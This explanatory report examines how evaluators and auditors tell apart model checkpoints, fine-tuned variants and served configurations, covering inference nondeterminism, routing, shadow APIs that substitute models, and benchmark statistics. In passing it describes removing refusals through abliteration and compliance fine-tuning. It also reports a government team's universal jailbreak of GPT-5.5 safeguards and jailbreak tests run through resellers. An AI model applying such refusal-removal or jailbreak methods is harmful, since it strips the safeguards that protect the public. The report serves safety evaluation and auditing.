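# Telling near-identical AI model checkpoints and fine-tuned variants apart in evaluation and auditing

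## What makes two model instances the same or different?

People usually refer to a large language model by its product name, such as GPT-4.1 or Llama 3.1 8B, and developers publish safety and capability results under these names. But one name can cover copies saved at different points in training, versions that someone has trained further, compressed copies, and services from several companies, each with its own settings. A test result applies to the particular copy and settings that produced it. Evaluators therefore need to establish which of these near-identical systems they tested, and auditors who return months later need to know whether that system is still in use.

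### From weights to text

A model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its weights are the numbers it learned in training, usually billions of them. Together with the architecture (the fixed sequence of calculations that uses them), the weights define the model. Given a prompt, the model produces one score, a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, give the formula for a token $i$ with logit $z_i$ at temperature $T$:

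$$P(i,T) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The serving software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation for the next token. Temperature is a setting, not something the model learned. Suppose only two tokens are possible, with logits 2 and 1. Their probabilities are 73% and 27% at temperature 1, and 88% and 12% at temperature 0.5. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of the most likely token approaches 100%. Always picking that token is called greedy decoding.

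The log probability of a token is the logarithm of its probability, by convention at temperature 1. Some services return log probabilities for the few most likely tokens along with the text. These are useful to an auditor because they show part of the model's probability distribution, while the text is only one sample from it.

### One training run, many models

Developers save a model's weights at intervals during training. Each saved copy is called a checkpoint or snapshot, and the one evaluators test may not be the one released. When OpenAI studied the worst-case risks of gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, it evaluated a near-final checkpoint. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe this checkpoint's capabilities as similar to the final model's, but warn that its results are not exactly comparable with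 those in the model card, which uses the release version.

Fine-tuning creates more variants by training an existing model further, usually on a small dataset, and it can change every weight. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is a fine-tuning method that uses fewer computing resources and leaves the original weights unchanged. For each weight matrix $W$ it targets, it trains two thin matrices $B$ and $A$, and the variant uses $W + BA$ in place of $W$. If $W$ is 4,096 by 4,096, it holds about 16.8 million numbers, while a LoRA of rank 8 adds only 65,536.

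Quantization stores or runs a model's weights at lower numerical precision to save memory and cost. A four-bit number can take only 16 values, so most weights shift a little. Abliteration edits the weights directly to remove a model's trained tendency to refuse. A developer can also leave out or reverse the refusal training and keep the resulting "helpful-only" version for internal testing.

Fine-tuning can quickly produce many checkpoints from a few models. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two small open models on two everyday instruction datasets. They repeated each training run with five random seeds and saved a checkpoint after each of five passes through the data. With a further set of runs on answers that one of the models had written itself, this produced 150 checkpoints. Each checkpoint's lineage,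 or ancestry, goes back to one of the two original models.

### Weights and served system

Most users never handle the weights directly. They send requests to an endpoint, an address that accepts requests for a named model. The provider, which runs the service behind the endpoint, may be a different company from the developer, which trained the model. Users interact with the served system, meaning everything that shapes an answer. For coding agents, *CertClaim* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) lists the weights, the sampling settings, the reasoning mode, the system prompt (standing instructions that the provider adds to every conversation) and other added context, and the numerical format. Filters and routing also belong on the list.

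Routing can change which model an evaluation measures. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, it described them as the same underlying model with different safeguards. Classifiers in front of Fable 5 redirected some requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, with a notice to the user. Fewer than 5% of sessions involved this fallback, but most requests about biology and chemistry triggered it. An evaluator who ran a biology benchmark through Fable 5 at launch would mostly have been scoring Opus 4.8.

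Text alone cannot, in general, show which layer of the served system caused a behaviour. *The Invisible Editorial Layer* (Camargo, 2026) gives a short proof. Let $P$ be a model's next-token distribution and $Q$ any other distribution over tokens that $P$ allows. A provider who adds $\log(Q/P)$ to each token's logit serves exactly $Q$, and so does a provider running a different model whose weights produce $Q$ directly. The paper is theoretical and does not show that any major provider steers its models this way.

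The natural unit for an evaluation result is the instance, meaning one exact set of weights with one exact configuration. *FLIPS* (Richardeau, Dashyan and colleagues, 2026) uses this definition because a regulator cares whether the model behaves as it did when audited.

### Four questions for an auditor

Two instances can be the same for one purpose and different for another. It helps to separate four questions.

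- Is this the reference model? The auditor holds a trusted copy, for example weights that the developer published, and compares the endpoint with it.
- Has it changed since last time? Here the point of comparison is an earlier sample from the same endpoint. This works for closed models too, but it cannot show that the earlier sample came from the right model.
- Which known variant is it? The auditor has a library of fingerprints, patterns in outputs or internals that identify a model, and looks for a match. "None of these" has to be a possible answer.
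- Which earlier model does it come from? This is the lineage question, and it matters most to developers who suspect that someone has copied their work.

A good lineage test should still match a model to its original after fine-tuning, quantization or a new system prompt, since a thief could make any of these changes. This tolerance makes it a poor safety check. Richardeau and colleagues ran LLMmap, an existing fingerprinting tool, on abliterated models, which have been edited to suppress refusals, and it generally identified them as the originals. That is the correct answer in a lineage dispute, but it would badly mislead someone checking whether the original's safety results still hold.

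A fine-tuned variant needs its own evaluation because it can behave very differently from the model it came from, as OpenAI's gpt-oss study shows. Wallace and colleagues gave the model extra reinforcement learning that rewarded it for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and with mild tuning the method preserved scores on general benchmarks. On one biology test with long written answers, the released model scored 0.0 because it refused. A variant trained both to comply and to do better at biology surpassed the human expert baseline on that test. OpenAI attributes the gains across its biology tests partly to the end of refusals and partly to added skill, so the released model's 0.0 did not measure what it knew.

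That variant was made deliberately, but ordinary fine-tuning can also change safety results. Fraser and colleagues used training data from which safety-related questions had been removed, then gave each checkpoint 440 unsafe requests. Fine-tuning on the standard datasets substantially raised the share of requests that each of the two open models fulfilled. The random seed also affected the results. In the most extreme case, the same base model, data and recipe scored 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another. Some of that gap probably comes from random sampling rather than a difference between the models, because the measurement used a temperature of 0.7.

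### Why the same weights give different answers

Random sampling can produce different text from identical requests to the same model whenever the temperature is above zero. An auditor who controls the software can fix the random seed or use greedy decoding, and might then expect identical text every time.

The same model can give different answers to the same prompt, even at temperature 0. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large open-weight Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature 0. The runs gave 80 distinct answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 went on to say that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and eight said "New York City".

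Rounding causes the trouble. Computers store a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. With three significant digits, 1230 + 4 rounds back to 1230, and adding another 4 leaves it at 1230. Adding the two 4s first gives a total of 1238, which rounds to 1240. A language model performs a huge number of these additions for every token.

Thinking Machines Lab argues that the order of additions changes between identical requests mainly because the batch size changes. Servers group together requests that arrive at about the same time, and the kernels (the low-level routines that do the arithmetic) split up their sums differently for different batch sizes. A user's answer can therefore depend on how busy the server was. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) points instead to parallel threads on the graphics processor, whose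 order of execution can vary. Thinking Machines Lab quotes this explanation and argues that it misses the main cause, because the calculations that produce each token give bit-for-bit identical results when the server repeats exactly the same batch.

This noise is usually too small to change which token the model chooses, but it can when two candidates are nearly tied. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, one run gave "know" 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while another run of the same model gave "know" 46.64% and "have" 46.65%. Once two runs choose different tokens, each later token depends on different preceding text.

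A model's benchmark scores can change with the hardware and batch size used to run it. Yuan and colleagues ran four models with greedy decoding under 12 combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size. For one small reasoning model on AIME'24, a mathematics test, accuracy had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points in a common 16-bit format and zero in 32-bit. AIME'24 has only 30 problems, so 9.15 points is about three answers. On a 500-problem test, the same model's standard deviation was 1.04 points.

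Batch-invariant kernels remove the noise that comes from server load by keeping the order of addition the same for each request, whatever the batch size. With them, all 1,000 of the Feynman answers were identical. They are slower, however. In Thinking Machines Lab's own test, a job that took 26 seconds with the standard software took 55 with a first deterministic version and 42 after some improvement. The serving engine SGLang has since adopted the approach, as *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (LMSYS, 2025) describes. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues object that the approach requires new kernels and imposes a fixed overhead, and they propose an alternative.

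The bigger limitation for outside auditors is that exact matching works only while the model, the serving software and the device all stay the same, as Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) explain in *DiFR*. An auditor and a commercial provider will rarely share all three. Chauvin and colleagues sent the letter "x" to GPT-4.1 over two weeks and found that the log probabilities fluctuated around their averages throughout.

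### Separating a real difference from noise

Identical copies of a model can give different answers to the same prompt, so a mismatch between two answers is weak evidence that the models differ. The usual remedy is a two-sample test, which checks whether two sets of samples come from the same distribution. The auditor collects answers from the reference model and from the endpoint and measures how far apart the two sets are. To judge whether that gap could be due to chance, the auditor can pool all the answers, split them at random into two new sets and measure the gap again, repeating this many times. If fewer than, say, 5% of the random splits give a gap at least as large as the original one, the auditor rejects the hypothesis that the two sources are the same.

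Two error rates describe how well such a test works. The false-accusation rate, or type-1 error rate, is how often the test rejects a provider that is serving the claimed model. At a rate of 5%, an auditor who checks 100 honest endpoints should expect to accuse about five of them. Power is how often the test detects a difference that exists. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) reports a median power of 77.4% for its best test against quantized and watermarked models, using an average of ten samples for each of 25 prompts. Power depends on the size of the change and the number of samples, so a power figure is hard to interpret without them.

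Many papers instead report AUC, the chance that a detector scores a changed model above an unchanged one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Chauvin and colleagues compute it by comparing each original model with itself 1,000 times and with each variant 1,000 times, then checking how well the two sets of scores separate. AUC is convenient for ranking detectors because it does not depend on the score threshold for calling a model "changed". An auditor still has to choose a threshold before accusing a provider, and if it is too low, many honest providers will be accused even when the detector's AUC is excellent.

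Calling a provider "honest" also requires a judgment about which changes are allowed. Lu and colleagues point out that a provider may switch the reasoning mode or add a system prompt without changing the model. They treat a test's rejection of any authorized configuration as a false accusation. An auditor who wants to know whether the exact instance has changed would count some of those rejections as successes.

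What an auditor can measure depends on their access to the model. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes three levels of access. Black-box access means sending queries and reading the answers. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, and the useful part for telling variants apart is usually the log probabilities. White-box access gives full access to the weights and internal activations and allows fine-tuning. External evaluators often have only black-box access, and the public rarely has much more. Chauvin and colleagues found that 23% of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 60 providers, returned log probabilities on request.

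## What goes wrong when evaluators do not know which variant they tested?

Evaluators have sometimes tested a different model from the one people use. This has happened in pre-release testing, in published scores and in everyday service. Some of these mismatches were mistakes, others were practices the developer had announced, and in a few cases somebody appears to have sold one model under another's name. Even after someone notices inconsistent results, it is often hard to tell which of these happened.

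### Before release

OpenAI released o1, a reasoning model, in December 2024 with a system card, the document in which a developer reports its safety tests. Readers found it odd that o1 did worse on many of the tests than o1-preview, the early version it was replacing. Dylan Patel, who runs the research firm SemiAnalysis, asked what OpenAI had done to make the model worse, and suspected heavy quantization or less reasoning time.

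An OpenAI employee who posts as Roon gave a simpler answer, in an exchange that the blogger thezvi reproduces in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*. Roon said OpenAI had run some of the benchmarks on an earlier checkpoint, which did not follow instructions as well as the released model. Roon informally explained that OpenAI published the results anyway because fast progress meant it had to write system cards more often, and because its "preparedness" tests were meant to certify that a model was not dangerous, rather than to show off its capabilities.

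If a checkpoint scores far below the level that would cause concern, and the released model is only slightly more capable, the conclusion probably still holds. But a safety test should put an upper limit on what the released model can do, and this one could not because the tested checkpoint was weaker than the release. OpenAI described its preparedness results as a lower bound on risk, since better prompting or further training might bring out more ability.

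The confusion also made extra work for readers. thezvi first wrote a review that treated the low scores as a failure to draw out o1's real abilities, then had to rewrite it after learning about the checkpoint. It was still unclear which version some of the outside testers had used. thezvi assumed that METR, an independent evaluator, had tested the full o1 because METR's results were so much better. Two days after receiving thezvi's questions, OpenAI had not given a substantive answer. A reader of the card could not tell which numbers belonged to the product, though none of this shows that o1 was dangerous or that OpenAI meant to mislead anyone.

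Testing unreleased checkpoints can be good practice, though, if the developer explains it. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) describes dangerous-capability tests on several snapshots that had been through broad safety training, several "helpful-only" snapshots that had not, and the final release candidate. Some snapshots did better on biological and chemical weapons tests, and others on hacking or autonomous work. Anthropic used all of their scores in its assessment, and many of the published figures come from whichever snapshot scored highest.

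When deciding whether a model needs stronger safeguards, it makes sense to assume it is as capable as its most capable variant. Refusals hide skill, as they did on gpt-oss's biology test, and testing a helpful-only snapshot avoids that problem. The final snapshot may also have done badly on a test by chance, or may have lost an ability that a little more training would restore.

However, the highest score is a poor estimate of how the released model performs. Suppose five snapshots are equally capable, and each test score has a random error with a standard deviation of two points. The best of the five scores will on average be about 2.3 points too high. That is fine for a safety ceiling but misleading in a comparison with another company's model. An outsider trying to reproduce the score through the public service might also wrongly conclude that Anthropic had since changed the model. To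 guard against this, Anthropic states that evaluations refer to the final, public snapshot unless the card specifies otherwise.

Outside testers of GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026, also worked on checkpoints. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, had access to two of them from 2 to 9 April, with OpenAI's biological content filters switched off. It ran its benchmarks on the later one and reports a score of 52.0% on a test of practical virology, higher than any other model it had tested or any human expert who took the test. Two weeks after this work ended, OpenAI disclosed in its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) that the checkpoints "differ slightly from the deployed model" and that SecureBio planned to repeat its evaluations on the deployed one.

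A slight difference is unlikely to overturn the virology result, but it could change refusal rates, which depend heavily on late training and on filters. In SecureBio's tests, the checkpoint refused harmful biology prompts less often than GPT-5.4. But the GPT-5.4 figure included that model's safety classifiers, while OpenAI had turned them off for the checkpoint. SecureBio therefore drew no conclusion about how well GPT-5.5 would refuse such prompts in deployment.

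The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, ran into a different problem with the same release. It spent six hours developing a universal jailbreak, a method that got past the safeguards on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times. According to OpenAI, "a configuration issue in the version provided" kept AISI from checking whether the final safeguards worked. AISI therefore had no test result, rather than a wrong one, for the safeguards that the public would get.

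OpenAI reports that its other outside testing campaigns covered the final configuration, which blocked every serious hacking jailbreak those campaigns had found and verified. This is useful evidence about known attacks, but it does not replace a new attempt by the team that had just broken the previous version. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) argues that the public had only OpenAI's word to rely on, while accepting that the updated safeguards might well be robust. OpenAI disclosed what it describes as an error, but it also released the model without waiting for that team to test the final configuration.

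Some gaps between what a developer tests and what it sells are deliberate. OpenAI treats GPT-5.5's safety results as strong evidence about GPT-5.5 Pro, which runs the same underlying model with more parallel computation per request. It tests Pro separately where it thinks this setting could change the risk. On a multiple-choice test of hard-to-find laboratory knowledge, experts working together set a baseline of 80%. GPT-5.5 stayed below it when OpenAI excluded refusals, and Pro reached 81.67%. The gap may be small, but someone using 80% as a warning threshold would reach a different conclusion about each product.

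The same reasoning can extend to a fine-tuned variant. GPT-Rosalind-5.5 is a biology model that OpenAI trained further from GPT-5.5 and offers to vetted organizations. OpenAI omitted results outside biology from its card because the model's abilities there are comparable to GPT-5.5's and it receives the same model-level safety training. OpenAI discloses this openly, and repeating the safety training addresses part of the concern. But Fraser and colleagues found that ordinary fine-tuning can change safety results, so a developer should measure whether the variant is still comparable after the extra training.

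A newer checkpoint can be more capable than an earlier one with the same name. AISI had already published results for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview when it received a later version. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the newer checkpoint completed a simulated attack on a company network in 6 of 10 attempts, and a second simulation, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10. AISI concluded that later iterations of a model can change its estimate of what the most advanced AI can do, even without a new model release. A reader who looked up only the first report on "Mythos Preview" would have underestimated the newer checkpoint.

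Such differences can be hard to interpret, however. The same post gives GPT-5.5 a score of 3 out of 10 on the company-network simulation, while OpenAI's card gives 1 out of 10 for what appears to be the same exercise. Neither document explains the gap. A different checkpoint or setup could have caused it, but chance alone could easily produce a gap this size when each score comes from only ten attempts.

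### In published scores

After release, a developer chooses which version's scores to advertise. In 2025, a variant of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick appeared on LM Arena, which ranks models by asking people to vote between pairs of answers. Critics said Meta had boosted its results by publishing scores from an internal version instead of the public one. Meta denied this. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, Meta's former chief AI scientist Yann LeCun later admitted that the company had "fudged" the benchmark results.

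LeCun's remark supports the critics' account, but it does not by itself establish which scores Meta fudged, or how. "Fudged" could mean that Meta tuned a special version to win votes, chose a favourable result from many test runs, or labelled a chart badly, and these call for different degrees of blame.

The launch of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 is better documented because the Internet Archive saved several copies of OpenAI's announcement. OpenAI published it on the afternoon of 3 September, withdrew it for reasons the company said were unrelated to the benchmarks, and republished it later that afternoon. Forlini compared the archived copies and found that several numbers had changed. Some changed again by the next day.

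| Result | First archived copy | After republication | 4 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, hallucination rate | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, hallucination rate | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's version of ExploitBench (hacking) | 5.5% | 11.5% | 11.5%, under review |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 83% | 80.5% | 83% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 87.8% | 78% | 83% |

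The ExploitBench figure is the clearest case of a variant problem. The score for GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, more than doubled between copies. OpenAI told Forlini that the higher figure, 11.5%, came from a reasoning level it does not sell for Sol, and that it was looking into restoring the lower figure. The product name was correct and the model may well have scored 11.5%, but customers could not have bought that configuration. Anyone who tried to check the number would have failed, and might have blamed their own setup.

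The changes look more like confusion than a plan to flatter Astra, though the archived pages are not enough to be sure. The changes to the mathematics scores did make Astra's lead over both rivals look larger for a while. But the ExploitBench change helped the older model, two of Anthropic's models gained between one and two points each on a health benchmark, and a hallucination rate halved and then returned to where it started. OpenAI explained that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points with the exact checkpoint, the scaffold (the software that lets a model use tools) and the run, and that it had made fixes so that the figures gave its best estimate of "available model performance".

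Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy raised the possibility of "benchmaxxing", or rerunning tests under different conditions until the score improves. They also complained that Astra's system card gave barely any detail about the hallucination test, not even the number of questions. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads evaluation research at the data company Snorkel AI, was less surprised. Chen told Forlini that checkpoints and settings are usually still changing in the last days before a launch, and that companies should report what changed whenever they revise a score.

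The changelog in Anthropic's card for Opus 4.6 shows how little work it would take to document changed results. It gives the date, old score, new score and reason. On 17 February 2026, for example, Anthropic lowered one result from 53.1% to 53.0% because a better detector had found three more cases of cheating.

The software around a model can change its score far more than any of these revisions. OpenAI announced a score of 99.99% for Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a test of general problem-solving. The Arc Prize Foundation, which created the test, measured 99.9% with a more powerful set of tools around the model and 63% with the standard set. Both figures can be accurate. OpenAI's announcement page did note that the score was the maximum at any effort level, so readers had some warning.

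### In everyday service

A provider can also send a request to a different model from the one the customer requested. Anthropic redirected some Claude Fable 5 requests to Claude Opus 4.8 and notified users, so an evaluator who recorded the notices could separate the two models' answers afterwards. Without that record, the evaluator would have both models' answers mixed together under one name.

Many companies can serve the same open-weight model, and their results differ. In a comparison of vendors serving Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, some scored only 61 to 72% similarity. Gao and colleagues likewise flagged 11 of 31 endpoints for Meta's Llama models. Low similarity means that results from one vendor may not carry over to another, but it doesn't show whether a vendor compressed the model, configured its software badly or did something worse.

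Errors inside a single company can be just as hard to spot. In August 2025 users began to complain that Claude was giving worse answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traces this to three overlapping bugs. The first began on 5 August, when the routing system started sending about 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for a forthcoming version with a much longer context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once). Software updates on 25 and 26 August introduced the other two bugs. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers sent far more requests to the wrong ones.

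InfoQ (2025) reports that the routing bug affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests at the worst hour, on 31 August. Another bug, a misconfiguration on some servers with Google's TPU chips, corrupted text as the model generated it. Each bug had different symptoms on different platforms. Many users saw nothing wrong while others saw a clear decline, and the problem at first looked like normal variation in performance.

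The effect on an evaluation would have depended on its date. When 0.8% of requests were misrouted, an average of four questions from a 500-question benchmark would have gone to the wrong servers, too few to notice. At 16%, the average would have been 80. Two evaluators who tested "Claude Sonnet 4" a month apart could have accurately reported different scores, and neither could have known why at the time. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, linked to Anthropic's explanation on 17 September, six weeks after the first bug began.

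Many users said they suspected Anthropic of quietly cutting quality to save money. Anthropic denied this, stating that it never reduces quality because of demand, time of day or server load, and that the bugs alone were to blame. The detail in the postmortem supports the denial, since a cost-cutting measure would be unlikely to come and go so irregularly across platforms. But the explanation comes entirely from the company, and customers could not test it independently. In April 2026, Transformer noted that Anthropic had again blamed bugs, since fixed, for a recent decline in its coding tool Claude Code.

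### Shadow APIs

Deception is a more serious possibility when the seller has no public reputation to lose. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic do not offer their models everywhere, and many researchers find the official prices high, so resellers have entered the market. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) call them shadow APIs, which they define as services that sell indirect access to well-known models, get around the developers' regional restrictions, and do not document where they send requests. The definition excludes gateways such as OpenRouter, which disclose their routing.

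To find out how common these services are in research, Zhang and colleagues started with 2,113 papers with public code from two 2024 conferences. They identified 92 projects that called language models through an API, and 21 of those used at least one shadow API. They then searched GitHub for the shadow APIs' addresses, checked the results for new addresses, and repeated this until they found no more. In total, they found 17 services in the code of 187 papers. Peer-reviewed conferences or journals had accepted 116 of the papers.

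Individuals who did not clearly identify themselves ran 15 of the 17 services. Four services had closed by the time the study was written up, so nobody can now test them to establish what they were serving. Most of the researchers behind the papers worked in places such as China, where the official services are restricted. Zhang and colleagues do not accuse them of misconduct, since few people knew about the risk and no rule required them to check.

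The team then examined three of the services in depth, labelled A, E and H. It bought access to eight models from each, for a total of 24 endpoints, including versions of GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek. It sent the same prompts with the same settings to each endpoint and to the developer's official API, and averaged three runs.

Gemini-2.5-flash correctly answered 83.82% of questions on MedQA, a set of questions from US medical licensing exams, through Google's official API, but averaged about 37% through the three shadow APIs. Its accuracy on a legal reasoning test was 40 to 43 points lower through the shadow APIs. A researcher who tested Gemini through any of these services would have greatly underestimated how well it answers medical questions.

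The study's evidence suggests that the resellers had not swapped in a cheaper model. The fingerprinting tool LLMmap matched all three endpoints to Gemini-2.5-flash in its library of known models, and their accuracy was almost the same. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the resellers may have served the real model with its "thinking" turned off or sharply reduced to save money.

Results on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, count against that guess. A model that cannot think at length should lose at least as much accuracy there as on a medical quiz, yet a two-sample test found no significant difference between these three endpoints and the official API. The test could have missed a real difference, but it seems about as likely that the services shared some fault in how they passed on the medical and legal prompts or cut off the answers. Zhang and colleagues list altered prompts and truncated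 text among the possible causes, and accept that performance figures alone are not enough to identify the right one.

The stronger evidence of substitution comes from other models. LLMmap's fingerprint check matched 11 of the 24 endpoints (45.83%) to a different model from the one on sale. Another three (12.5%) matched the right name, but their answers were unusually far from the official model's. Service H's GPT-4o-mini looked like Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model. Two services appeared to answer requests for DeepSeek-Reasoner with DeepSeek-Chat, which does not reason at length before replying.

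Zhang and colleagues checked the reliability of LLMmap's fingerprints on six endpoints they built, three honest and three serving a known substitute. LLMmap wrongly flagged an honest endpoint in 3% of decisions and missed a substitute in 5%. At a 3% error rate, 24 honest endpoints would produce about one false alarm at most, so chance does not explain the 11 failures. Model Equality Testing, the two-sample test from Gao and colleagues, also found differences, rejecting equality in 40 of 66 comparisons, each between a shadow endpoint and the official API on one benchmark. If all the services were faithful, a few rejections would be normal.

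That is strong evidence that many endpoints did not behave like the official ones, but weaker evidence that LLMmap correctly identified the models behind them. LLMmap matched two services' GPT-5 endpoints to GLM-4-9B, an open-weight model with nine billion parameters, yet their accuracy on AIME 2025 was only 2 to 8 points below the real GPT-5's. A model that small should have done much worse. Zhang and colleagues note this discrepancy and suggest that a substitute can perform about as well as the real model on standard tests. A simpler explanation is that the model actually being served was missing from LLMmap's library and GLM-4-9B was the nearest entry.

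In four of the 11 failures, the fingerprint matched a larger or newer model from the same family, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5-mini. The customer still gets results for the wrong model, but simple cost-cutting doesn't easily explain these substitutions. A reseller might make them because of sloppy routing or because it had spare credit for the better model.

Benchmarks can hide a swap as well. The team ran Qwen2.5-7B directly and compared it with the official GPT-4o-mini. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the two scored 42.93% and 44.61%, so a buyer who checked only that test would not have noticed a swap. On AIME 2025, however, they scored 3.33% and 14.44%. Across the 24 endpoints, a service's price relative to the official rate did not predict how much accuracy its customers lost.

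For safety research, the errors went in both directions. Zhang and colleagues disguised harmful requests with known jailbreak methods and scored the answers from 0 to 1 for harmfulness. With a method that scrambles the order of a request's characters, the official Gemini-2.5-flash scored 0.90 and the shadow versions about 0.67. A researcher using the shadow versions would have reported that Google's model resisted the attack better than it does. With another method, GPT-5-mini scored 0.04 through service A and 0.02 through the official service, but both scores are too close to zero for the difference to mean much.

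Zhang and colleagues caution that a difference in accuracy, speed or style shows that an endpoint does not reproduce the official one, but not why. A fingerprint match supports a particular identity without proving it, and cannot reveal whether the substitute was fine-tuned or quantized. They use the phrase "deceptive model claim" when a service sells a model under one name and its fingerprint matches a different model. By their definition, the phrase describes the mismatch and does not establish that the operator intended to deceive. The operator might, for example, have bought access from another reseller and been deceived too.

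The identity findings cover only services A, E and H between September and December 2025. The other 14 services may be better or worse, and any of them can change its source without notice. Passing both checks is weak evidence that a service runs the official model, because a close enough imitation could also pass. The team chose not to repeat the experiments in the 187 papers, partly to keep their authors anonymous, so it is unknown how many of their results would change on the official models.

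## Can benchmark scores tell two checkpoints apart?

Running a benchmark on an endpoint and comparing the score with the published one can expose a gross failure, as it did with some of the shadow APIs. Two checkpoints of one model are harder to tell apart because their true scores may differ by only a point, and most benchmarks have too few questions to detect a gap that small. A matching score is also weak evidence that the endpoint serves the real model, because a cheap substitute can score almost as well on some tests.

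### How precise is a score?

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a benchmark's questions as a random sample from a much larger pool that could test the same skill. Suppose a model would get a fraction $p$ of the whole pool right. Its result on one random question is then 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise, which has a variance of $p(1-p)$. Averaging over $n$ independent questions divides the variance by $n$. The standard error, roughly the typical distance between the measured accuracy and the true one, is the square root:

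$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For a model at 80% on 500 questions, this is 1.8 percentage points. When two checkpoints A and B take separate tests, their variances add:

$$SE_{A-B} = \sqrt{\frac{p_A(1-p_A) + p_B(1-p_B)}{n}}$$

When both checkpoints score near 80%, the standard error of the difference is 2.5 points. A gap is significant at the usual 5% level only if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, so the two scores would have to differ by about five points.

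To find how many questions a smaller gap needs, let $V$ be the variance of the difference on a single question, so that the standard error is $\sqrt{V/n}$. A test will detect a true gap $\delta$ 80% of the time if $\delta$ lies 0.84 standard errors beyond the 1.96 threshold. Solving for $n$ gives

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \, V}{\delta^2}$$

For separate tests at 80%, $V$ is 0.32. Detecting a one-point gap then takes about 25,000 questions per checkpoint.

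Evaluators need far fewer questions if they give both checkpoints the same ones and compare the results question by question. On each question the difference is +1 if only A is right, −1 if only B is right, and 0 otherwise. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) shows that the variance of this difference is $d - \delta^2$, where $d$ is the share of questions that exactly one checkpoint gets right and $\delta$ is the gap in accuracy. If $d$ is 6%, detecting a one-point gap takes only about 4,700 questions, of which A alone would get about 165 right and B alone about 118. McNemar's test (1947) uses only the questions that exactly one checkpoint gets right, and calculates how likely a fair coin would be to split them at least this unevenly.

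Pairing helps more when two models are more alike. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that, on many benchmarks, the paired variance is close to $p(1-p)$, half the variance that separate tests would give. For near-identical checkpoints, the paired variance can be much lower.

| Comparison, both models near 80% | $V$ | Standard error on 500 questions | Questions needed to detect one point |
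|---|---|---|---|
| Separate tests | 0.32 | 2.5 points | 25,100 |
| Paired, typical pair of models | 0.16 | 1.8 points | 12,600 |
| Paired, 6% disagreement | 0.06 | 1.1 points | 4,700 |
| Paired, 3% disagreement | 0.03 | 0.8 points | 2,350 |

Kübler and colleagues tried paired tests on compressed models, using six benchmarks with about 25,000 questions in total. Storing an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's attention cache (its working record of the text so far) in 8-bit form lowered its score by 0.79 points. A drop that large would occur by chance about once in 60,000 times. The same change lowered a 70-billion-parameter model's score by 0.29 points over about 20,000 questions, which they also count as a detection, though it is borderline. Their rule flags a model if any of three tests falls below the 5% level, so in the worst case it could wrongly flag 15% of unchanged models.

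Pairing requires both models' results on each question, which outsiders seldom have. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as its original and found that none came with question-level results for the tasks in the claim. An auditor who has only a published score from 500 questions cannot reduce that score's 1.8-point standard error by running more questions.

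Asking each question several times also helps, because part of the error comes from random variation in a model's answers. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang estimates that two models must differ by about 11 points for single, unpaired runs to tell them apart. Pairing the questions and averaging repeated answers reduces this to between two and four points.

The remaining error comes from the choice of questions. It matters less to someone who only wants to know whether two endpoints run the same model, because they don't need to generalize to a larger pool of questions. If one endpoint reliably gets a particular question right more often than the other, the two differ, even if the gap would vanish on another test. But averaging over all the questions is a poor way to find such differences, because they can cancel out.

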